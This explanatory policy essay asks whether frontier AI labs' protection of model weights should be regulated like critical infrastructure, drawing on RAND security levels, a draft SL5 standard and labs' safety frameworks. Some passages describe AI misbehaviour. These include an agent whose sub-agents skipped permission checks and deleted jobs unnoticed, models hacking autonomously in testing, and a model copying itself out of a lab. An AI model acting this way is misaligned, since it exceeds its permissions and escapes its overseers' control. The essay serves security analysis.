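# Should the security of frontier AI model weights be regulated like critical infrastructure?

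## Model weights, their theft, and the three proposals

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model can do. Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, store these numbers in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. Policymakers, security specialists and the labs disagree about who should decide how well to protect the weights. Some proposals would treat weights much as the United States treats the power grid and banks, which it classes as critical infrastructure. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating national effect.

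Theft is already a risk. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of two leading labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the finding that both companies stand at or just below the third of five levels on a widely used scale of weight protection, which is enough to stop criminal gangs but not a government's hackers.

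### What a thief gets

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, converts text into lists of numbers. It combines these lists with its weights through layers of multiplication and addition to produce a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the text that actually followed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay fixed. To run the model, an operator loads them onto chips and does the arithmetic. This works equally well on anyone's chips, so a copy of the weights is as good as the original.

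Stealing a model is also far cheaper than training one, because the thief pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. According to RAND, a thief would still need computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how its layers fit together. The architecture is a weak barrier, since an engineer can memorise it and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

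The developer's controls also give no lasting protection once the weights are stolen. Filters, usage logs and the power to close an account are part of the service the lab runs around its model, so the thief's copy does not include them. Labs also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

Possessing a model's weights therefore differs from having access to the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considers capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, on the day Anthropic announced a limited release. That was a serious lapse, but a company can shut out an intruder who is only using its service, which it can't do to someone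 running a copy of the weights on their own machines. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of another, is a separate problem. It copies some of the capability without the weights, so even perfect security for the weights would not stop it.

### Why a theft can go unnoticed and cannot be undone

Stealing weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the lab's model keeps answering customers and the transfer may be the only trace of the theft. The size of frontier models helps the defender here, as RAND pointed out. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A thief could move that much in under six hours at 100 megabytes per second, but the flow would stand out against the small volume of text that a model sends to its users. At one megabyte per second, the transfer would be easier to hide but would take about 23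 days, giving the defender more time to catch it. But labs also move large volumes of data for their own purposes, which gives a thief some cover, and an insider with a storage drive could avoid the network entirely.

Known leaks are a poor guide to how often theft happens. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had been "irreversibly leaked". It cited press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks became known because copies appeared in public, but an intelligence service that stole a model would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

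A theft of model weights cannot be undone because nobody can recall a copy. A company can change a stolen password and a bank can replace stolen card numbers, but a lab cannot disable stolen weights. Even if it retires its own version of the model, the stolen one keeps working, and its holder can duplicate it at almost no cost. The stolen model does lose value as newer models surpass it, so the lab's loss depends partly on how far ahead the model was and how long it would have stayed there. Once weights are openly available, RAND noted, securing particular copies has no further value, so the dispute over weight security concerns only models whose developers keep them closed.

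### Who holds the weights

Companies other than the labs also hold model weights. AWS explains in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, it runs each outside developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer cannot enter. Security there depends on Amazon as well as on the lab. Commercial partners may also have rights to the weights. Under terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights covering the weights and architecture of OpenAI's models. Amended terms announced by OpenAI in April 2026 give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and let OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider. A licence does not show where copies of the weights are stored, but more hosts generally mean more places to defend, and a rule that bound only the labs could miss some of them.

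Labs also hold models that the public cannot use, and these can be stronger than the ones on sale. Fortune (2026) found in March that Anthropic had left draft documents unsecured, including one that described an unreleased model as the most capable it had trained. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with early customers and said that the lapse did not involve its AI systems. Some models stay in limited release for months. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic was giving about 200 organisations access to Mythos, a model it had called too dangerous for general release.

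In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect a further shift towards internal models. They argue that as AI takes over more of a lab's research, the lab will earn more by using a model to speed up that research than by offering it to customers. A security rule that took effect only at public release would then come too late for the models most worth stealing.

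### Three answers to who should decide

One proposal is to let each lab judge how dangerous its models are, choose its own safeguards and pay for them, with no regulator able to overrule it. In favor of this, weights are a lab's most valuable property, so it has a commercial reason to guard them, and the large labs have money and expertise that few regulators could match. Some also spend heavily on security without being legally required to. According to EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft.

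In the same prospectus, however, the company warns investors that safety measures may slow it against its competitors. This competitive pressure is the central objection to self-regulation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how other American industries enforce security, points out that a lab in a race may see security measures as slowing its progress, and may have less reason to invest in security if it believes its rivals are not investing. A published promise does not remove that pressure, because the company can revise it. Moreover, a company will pay to protect its revenue and its lead, but it has much less reason to pay to protect people whom a foreign government might harm with a stolen model.

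Another proposal is to set enforceable standards by law. A legislature, or an agency it authorizes, would set a level of protection that every covered company must reach, an outside party would check compliance, and companies that fell short would face penalties. In the version that Mitch and colleagues sketch, developers of high-risk models would submit security plans for approval and undergo inspections and test attacks by government specialists, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations in the worst cases. Strict rules might shut out smaller firms and slow American labs while Chinese competitors work under looser ones. Mitch and colleagues also concede that AI so far offers few precedents for how a private company's security failure can cause wide social harm, whereas such precedents justified regulating nuclear power and electricity. Much of the disagreement over mandates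 is about whether to wait for such a precedent, given that a theft of weights may go unnoticed and cannot be undone.

The remaining proposal is that government should share the work. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about the states that target them, government teams would attack the labs' systems to find weaknesses, and officials would help vet staff with access to the weights. Labs already hire some of this expertise. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had hired from the Central Intelligence Agency and that Anthropic had recruited intelligence veterans to watch for risks among its own staff. But hiring former officers does not give a lab access to a government's current secret reporting or its legal powers to investigate job applicants. Thiergart and colleagues, whose draft drew on lab security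 staff and government specialists, leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a top intelligence service. They suggest that labs may need classified contracts or new legal authority to close the gap.

Self-regulation and legal standards conflict over who decides how much security is enough. Shared work concerns who supplies the means to achieve it, so it can be combined with either. Mitch and colleagues pair it with self-regulation in the lightest of their four models, and their strictest model also relies on government test attacks. The two models in between are a set of security conditions for labs that want to sell to the federal government and a voluntary industry certificate that binds the labs that seek it. They expect legal mandates to provide the most security and burden industry the most, and voluntary cooperation to do the least of both. Those ratings are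 judgments based on seven case studies and 17 interviews, and nobody has yet tried any of the four models on frontier labs at full scale.

### The grid, the banks and the protection of a secret

The power grid is the usual model for binding security rules. Companies that own or operate the bulk power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines of North America, must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes and enforces them. In the United States, a government agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), approves the standards and oversees their enforcement. The parallel with AI is that many utilities are private companies, foreign states have reason to attack them, and most of the harm from a blackout falls on people other than the utility. The arrangement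 is also attractive because engineers from the industry draft the rules and a public agency backs them.

Bank regulation relies more on continuing scrutiny. In the United States, examiners from federal agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency review a bank's operations year after year and can demand changes, often in confidence. Like frontier labs, large banks are few, rich and technically complicated, and they change faster than written rules can. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, borrows from the oversight of banks and nuclear plants. It would place federal examiners inside the leading labs, with full access to facilities and models, to test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

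Neither comparison fits exactly. Grid rules mainly protect the continuity of a service, while weight security protects a secret, and this difference affects almost everything one might borrow. Spares such as a second control centre or reserve generators make a grid safer, whereas each extra copy of a model's weights is another thing to steal. People notice a blackout at once, and engineers can restore the power. A theft of weights may leave no sign, and nothing can make the weights secret again. Regulators can also judge grid rules by counting outages, but a lab with no known thefts may have excellent security or may have missed a theft.

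Banks must keep payments running every day and keep account details private. But most of a bank's secrets are replaceable, because it can cancel a card and refund a customer. Among the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied, the rules for contractors that hold classified government information are closer in this respect to what a lab needs, though they come up less often in the debate than the grid does. However, Thiergart and colleagues want labs to protect the integrity and availability of their models as well as their confidentiality, since an attacker might prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it. Experience with the grid is more directly useful against sabotage.

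Whichever answer a country chooses, it has to settle five practical matters. Standards set what a company must do or achieve. Checks and penalties determine whether anyone discovers that a company has fallen short and what happens if they do; Mitch and colleagues found that regimes weak in requirements, verification or enforcement left more gaps in security. Liability rules determine who pays for the harm after a theft, and therefore how much a company could save by preventing one. Information sharing lets one lab learn from an attack on another, or from what an intelligence agency knows, if companies do not fear punishment for what they reveal. Direct government help covers work that companies cannot do well alone, such as simulating an attack by a hostile intelligence service or using state powers to investigate employees' backgrounds.

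## What it takes to keep weights from a state

Any rule for protecting weights needs to specify which attackers it should stop, because measures that stop a criminal gang may do little against an intelligence service. Most of the debate relies on RAND's 2024 report for this. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier labs. They sorted attackers into five classes, estimated which methods each class could use, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class.

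### Attackers, methods and levels

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring a thief closer to copying the weights. Many come from ordinary cybercrime: exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords, breaking the access-control system, or bypassing it by finding a less protected copy. Some are specific to AI, such as tampering with the machine-learning software a lab relies on. Others require physical access or human agents. An attacker might tap cables, pick up the faint signals that computers emit, enter a building, corrupt a supplier, or bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

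Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere, and some are cheap. A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180. The methods work independently of each other, so strong software security does not make up for a careless supplier. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A security team that has only faced criminals may have no defence against those eight.

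| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, logs of every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
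| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services, the best of which can run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers |

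At SL3, a lab must assume an attacker may already be inside, so it cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and gives them software that lets them use the model without copying it. Most of these protections still depend on software working as intended.

At SL4, a lab can no longer trust software alone at the critical points, because states hold stocks of zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The lab has to move its most important limits into hardware, for example with a device that physically cannot pass data above a set rate. It also needs confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted and out of reach of the rest of the machine. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience considerably more than the levels below it.

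At SL5, all weights except copies in production use are kept on a network with no link to the outside world. Security takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not connect an outside device even to diagnose a critical fault. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Security reviews reported in December 2026 found that frontier labs are still at or just below SL3.

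The evidence for the upper security levels is weaker than for the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. They also disagreed about whether access must be limited to the low tens of people, and whether output limits can work without severely impairing legitimate use. RAND offered the lists for calibration, and explicitly not as a complete standard or compliance regime, so a legislature that copied them into law would be going beyond their intended use.

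RAND cited a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical infrastructure in the United States, and concluded that the security requirements and resources in those sectors do not reliably keep states out. The power grid may therefore be a useful model for enforcing security rules, but its level of protection would be too low for weights that a state wants to steal.

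### The first draft of an SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published preliminary draft requirements for SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, which wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's existing access to networks. The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. This first version covers only the work a lab must begin years ahead.

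The design starts with a network that has no external connections. Inside it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers cannot open an interactive coding session there. They can experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, where code has no direct access to the weights.

A hardware cap limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that a theft would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed it. The draft leaves the figure to each lab. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the lab wants a theft over the network to take at least two years. The enclave can then release about 32 kilobytes per second, or roughly 8,000 tokens of plain text. If each running copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second, 160 copies would reach that limit. A lab with thousands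 of automated researchers would have to keep most of their output inside. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or sending out only a high-level plan for a weaker model to carry out. The method also depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output, so it would protect a small model poorly.

The buildings follow the rules for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. They have continuous walls, shielding against radio signals, almost no windows and no wireless devices. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Two fully vetted people must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access, and those in the higher tiers must report foreign contacts and travel.

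Chips may be the hardest part to speed up. An enclave needs AI chips whose memory the host computer cannot access, even when an attacker controls that computer. Chipmakers have to build in this protection before they finalise a design, so labs must request it years ahead. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. If a government waited for a theft before requiring SL5, neither the buildings nor the chips would be available.

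The draft contains no estimate of lost productivity, but its design suggests where some of the losses would occur. Training a model across several sites may become infeasible, because large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. One speculative workaround is to carry the updates between sites by hand once a day. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that the extreme separation of information usual in government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on labs. She also said that US clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data center.

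Serving customers is a larger problem, because a network without external connections cannot answer requests from the public. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could serve a model to users at SL5 at all. RAND likewise said more research was needed before models in commercial use could meet SL5. With present technology, a law requiring SL5 for all frontier models would come close to a ban on selling them online. SL5 is much better suited to a model that a lab uses only for its own research, which is the main case the draft was designed for.

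Some gaps remain even in theory. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably detect training data poisoned by a skilled adversary, and they are unsure whether a company's own security chief can credibly certify its buildings.

### What ordinary data-center standards leave out

A regulator may not be able to avoid all this by requiring a certificate that data centers already hold. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogues and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The foundation found most of the existing controls sound, but they were designed for a different kind of facility.

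Conventional standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center. In a training cluster, thousands of chips exchange huge volumes of data with each other over connections that have no natural inspection point. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may be unable to keep up. Administrators control the machines through a separate management network, and an intruder who takes it over can spread across the whole cluster.

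During a long training run, a lab regularly saves the model's current weights as a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. Existing standards do not adequately cover the systems that store these checkpoints, a particularly clear omission because each one is a portable copy of the model. The standards also do not usually require protection against leaked electronic signals outside classified sites, or provide a shared vocabulary for incidents such as the theft of weights. Without shared terms, companies could classify the same event differently, which would hamper any duty to report incidents.

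The Foundation for American Innovation recommends adding to NIST's high-impact controls as a near-term remedy. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft the same way. Under the foundation's proposal, labs would treat checkpoint storage as highly sensitive, isolate the management network and prepare response plans for stolen weights. These steps cost far less than SL5. But the foundation's analysis covers only training, and a model in commercial use runs on more machines, often in buildings that other companies own.

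### What is known about theft by states

Politicians and journalists use the word "theft" for copying weights, taking a lab's documents, and distillation, although the evidence for each is very different.

Public evidence that a state has copied a frontier lab's weights is lacking. Models from Meta and Mistral have leaked, but RAND attributed neither leak to a state. In July 2026, the House Intelligence Committee heard from former officials about espionage against American labs. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. These are informed judgments about motive and opportunity,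 and the article mentions no stolen model.

Attempts to steal weights are even harder to count. A lab that blocks an intrusion early may never learn what the intruder was after, and has little reason to publicise it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of known attempts is weak evidence that none have occurred.

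Theft of documents is better established. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* reports Senate testimony that a Google engineer stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company. Thiergart said the engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design. The case shows that an insider could take valuable secrets from one of the best-defended companies, but these secrets were not weights.

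The evidence of distillation is much stronger. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies used shared subscriptions and networks of intermediaries to get around geographic limits, and switched to another route when a lab blocked one. They assessed that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. Being aware of the extraction is not the same as directing it, so the advisory is better evidence of corporate conduct than of a state operation.

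Reports often confuse distillation with the theft of weights. In April 2026, the White House published a memo on distillation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the memo described foreign entities breaking into American networks to extract models. But the passage quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and prompts that defeat a model's restrictions. Someone with such an account collects the model's answers, and the weights never leave the lab. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods only because its study covered mimicking a model as well as copying it.

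### What weight security buys

Critics can fairly ask why a lab should accept such costs when a rival has easier ways to catch up, such as distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, describes distillation as a cheap way to improve weaker models and doubts that the American plan to counter it will worry Chinese labs. The three agencies concluded that distillation makes development faster and cheaper.

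A rival can also learn how a lab trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance. At that rate, a year of improvements lets a developer get almost three times as much from the same chips.

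Such an insight may be only a few lines of code, or something a researcher can explain over dinner. A cap on outgoing data that would delay a two-terabyte file for years cannot stop something that small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to obtain insights, and their main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people understand the whole. At the highest levels, this could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations, which the team expects to hurt productivity more than securing weights does. A lab could therefore protect its weights to SL4 and still have much of its knowledge stolen.

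Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise the most serious doubt. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models performed close to the frontier and that American businesses already used them widely. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments suggest China either already has models with strong hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. If a free model will match a stolen one within months, the theft gives the thief only a few months' advantage.

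The case for protecting weights depends on how much those months are worth. A new model may be able to find flaws in software that power companies and hospitals use, and defenders need time to repair them. A state that steals the model at the start of that period can search for the same flaws without the lab knowing. The state's lead is also longer than the time open-weight models take to match a released model, because labs use models internally before releasing them. If a lab uses a model internally for six months, and open-weight models match it nine months after release, a state that steals it on the first day has it fifteen months before an open-weight equivalent exists.

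The thief's ability to strip out safeguards also matters only during this lead. Retraining can remove safeguards from open-weight models too, so a stolen model adds danger only where it can do something that open models can't. The strongest unreleased models may be able to do a great deal that open models can't.

The easier routes also have limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, said that copies made by distillation do not match the full capabilities of American models. Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot query, so theft is the most direct route to a model that a lab keeps for itself. A rival that obtains only a lab's insights must still gather the data and train the model, which takes many advanced chips. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI under President Biden, told the July hearing that chips were a large structural advantage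 for the United States. Stolen weights would let a rival with fewer chips skip training.

The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, which also complicates the argument from open-weight models. If labs managed to curb distillation, open-weight models might fall further behind, and the labs' own weights would become more valuable to steal.

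Thiergart gives a different reason for strong security, which would hold even if China had already caught up. She argues that once AI does much of AI research, a rival could gain a lasting advantage by sabotaging a lab at the critical moment, and other capable states would also have reasons to attack. Her scenario depends on research accelerating very rapidly, which is uncertain. But many defences against theft also protect against sabotage, so a lab that doubts the value of secrecy may still want them.

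All this supports strict protection for a small number of models, especially those well ahead of anything public, and for a limited time. It gives much less reason to apply SL5 protection to a model that open-weight developers are about to match.

### How flaw-finding AI moves the levels

RAND defined each level by the attacker it should stop, but it estimated what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that their abilities might change. AI has since made zero-days easier to find. In May 2025, Thiergart described how someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find one in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. A year later, witnesses told a congressional hearing that criminals had for the first time used AI to develop a working attack on a zero-day, the news agency IANS reported in *AI Cyber Risks, China Concerns Dominate US Hearing* (2026).

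The states in RAND's fourth class of attackers differed from the criminals in its third partly in having a large stock of zero-days. A criminal group with an AI model that is good at finding software flaws may now be able to break into software as well as a state can, though it still lacks a state's spies, access to suppliers and ability to enter buildings. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. A lab could therefore satisfy every item on the 2024 list for SL3 and no longer be safe from the criminals that SL3 is meant to stop.

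Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, but they must fix every important flaw, while an attacker needs only a few. The shift raises the value of protections that still work when software fails, such as isolated storage and hardware caps on outgoing data. RAND reserved these for SL4 and above, but labs may soon need them to defend against criminals.

The attacker may also be the model itself. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported in December that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies after frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out of a lab as a kind of insider threat. They expect defences against states to cover much of this danger, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

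## How well labs protect weights without a mandate

According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact rating, because outsiders cannot see many of the controls that separate one level from the next. But it does not show that the rating was too low, since outsiders can miss weaknesses as easily as safeguards. Anthropic also concedes the main point. In its August 2026 risk report, it put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together new zero-days, out of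 scope for its current protections, and said that no frontier developer can yet stop them.

### What the labs disclose about their defences

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It protects its more capable models at the third level, ASL-3, and gives its less capable models less protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, and described the ASL-2 protections for the older Claude Sonnet 4 as less extensive.

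According to a cybersecurity blog's reading of the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. RAND's definition of SL3 covers roughly the same attackers, but it also includes disgruntled employees, while Anthropic leaves out any insider it considers sophisticated.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights. It limits how fast data can leave, requires two people to authorize access, and lets only approved programs run. Staff use hardware security keys, and anyone with a privileged cloud account must log in again every hour. Some of these controls resemble measures that RAND expects only at its higher security levels. However, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but without them outsiders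 have to take the company's word for how completely any one control works.

The August report also describes a failure of internal monitoring. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent launched further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. If an agent had copied a file instead, there would have been no such damage to notice. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters.

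Less is public about the other labs, and much of it concerns buildings and people. Constantin describes Financial Times reporting that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with tented spaces and turnstiles. OpenAI hired a veteran of the Federal Bureau of Investigation to run corporate security in August 2025, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Other Meta staff cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there. These precautions suggest that the labs take espionage seriously, but they reveal little about how well the servers that hold the weights are protected.

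Outsiders also find flaws in labs' products. In *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, Rao (2026) reported in September that hackers in a bug-hunting program had used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product. Rao does not mention any access to weights.

Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder for three reasons. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Stealing weights also becomes a more attractive way to get an unrestricted model as labs verify customers more strictly and make distillation less useful, so a lab that succeeds against distillation needs better weight security than before.

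### What the labs have promised

All the large American labs have published frameworks that tie security to what a model can do. These include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and shorter frameworks from Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Labs revise these documents often, so these four, which date from 2025, show what each company promised at the time.

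| Lab and date of framework | Capability that triggers the promise | Security promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" security standard; at the "Critical" level, a halt to development until it has defined a stricter standard |
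| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Dangerous capability in weapons or hacking; acceleration of AI research; automation of AI research | About SL2 for weapons and hacking, SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for automation, all as recommendations |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "Critical" risk of catastrophic misuse | Access for a small group and protection against theft; at the "Critical" level, a halt to development |
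| xAI, August 2025 | None; the promise covers its critical model information generally | Protection against a motivated thief who is not a state |

None of the five labs firmly promises to keep out a top intelligence service. Google DeepMind came close by naming SL4 as the security level for models that could automate AI research, but it also argued that one lab's security does society much less good if other labs stay vulnerable. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

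Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and security roughly at SL4 appears only in the recommendations. That recommendation covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security research projects and close monitoring of its internal development. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own.

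Company officers do most of the checking. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group advises, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk report is adequate, then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk because of other developers' models.

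Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the redactions are so heavy that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that it had not done so for the August report. About once a year, a third party also checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether the safeguards work. The policy does not require an outside team to try to steal the weights.

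### How the promises have changed

Anthropic keeps a public changelog of its policy, so its revisions are easy to trace. In May 2025, it narrowed the group of attackers that its ASL-3 standard must stop. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. About a week later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

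Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the main danger at that level of capability was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It considered tricks for getting past the model's refusals more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. This reasoning holds if the thief keeps the model private, but a thief who published it would give everyone an unguarded copy.

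Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The rewrite replaced that commitment with the split between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic also stopped listing the controls it would need for future models, saying that fixed lists had proved too rigid. It now publishes its security goals in a separate roadmap and says they are not hard commitments.

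Anthropic's updates to its roadmap show how such goals can change. It planned to build a trial version of a research environment under extreme security, with a first phase due on 15 May 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the phase to 30 September and moved the staff to more general hardening. It also reported that, after early discussions, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. The draft SL5 standard starts from an isolated network, so a leading lab doubted that the best available design could be ready in time.

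By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under these conditions, mostly to measure how much the conditions would reduce productivity, but it had not built matching physical protection. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to put them in place, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A second prototype checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. The work therefore continued despite the doubts raised in May, but a prototype is still far from a network on which a whole company can train its models.

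Anthropic's target date for the general hardening is 1 July 2027. It will judge success by whether it completes "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, not by whether it can stop a given class of attacker. The company thinks it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which is the point at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. The models that most need protection could therefore exist months before Anthropic finishes a program that does not promise SL4.

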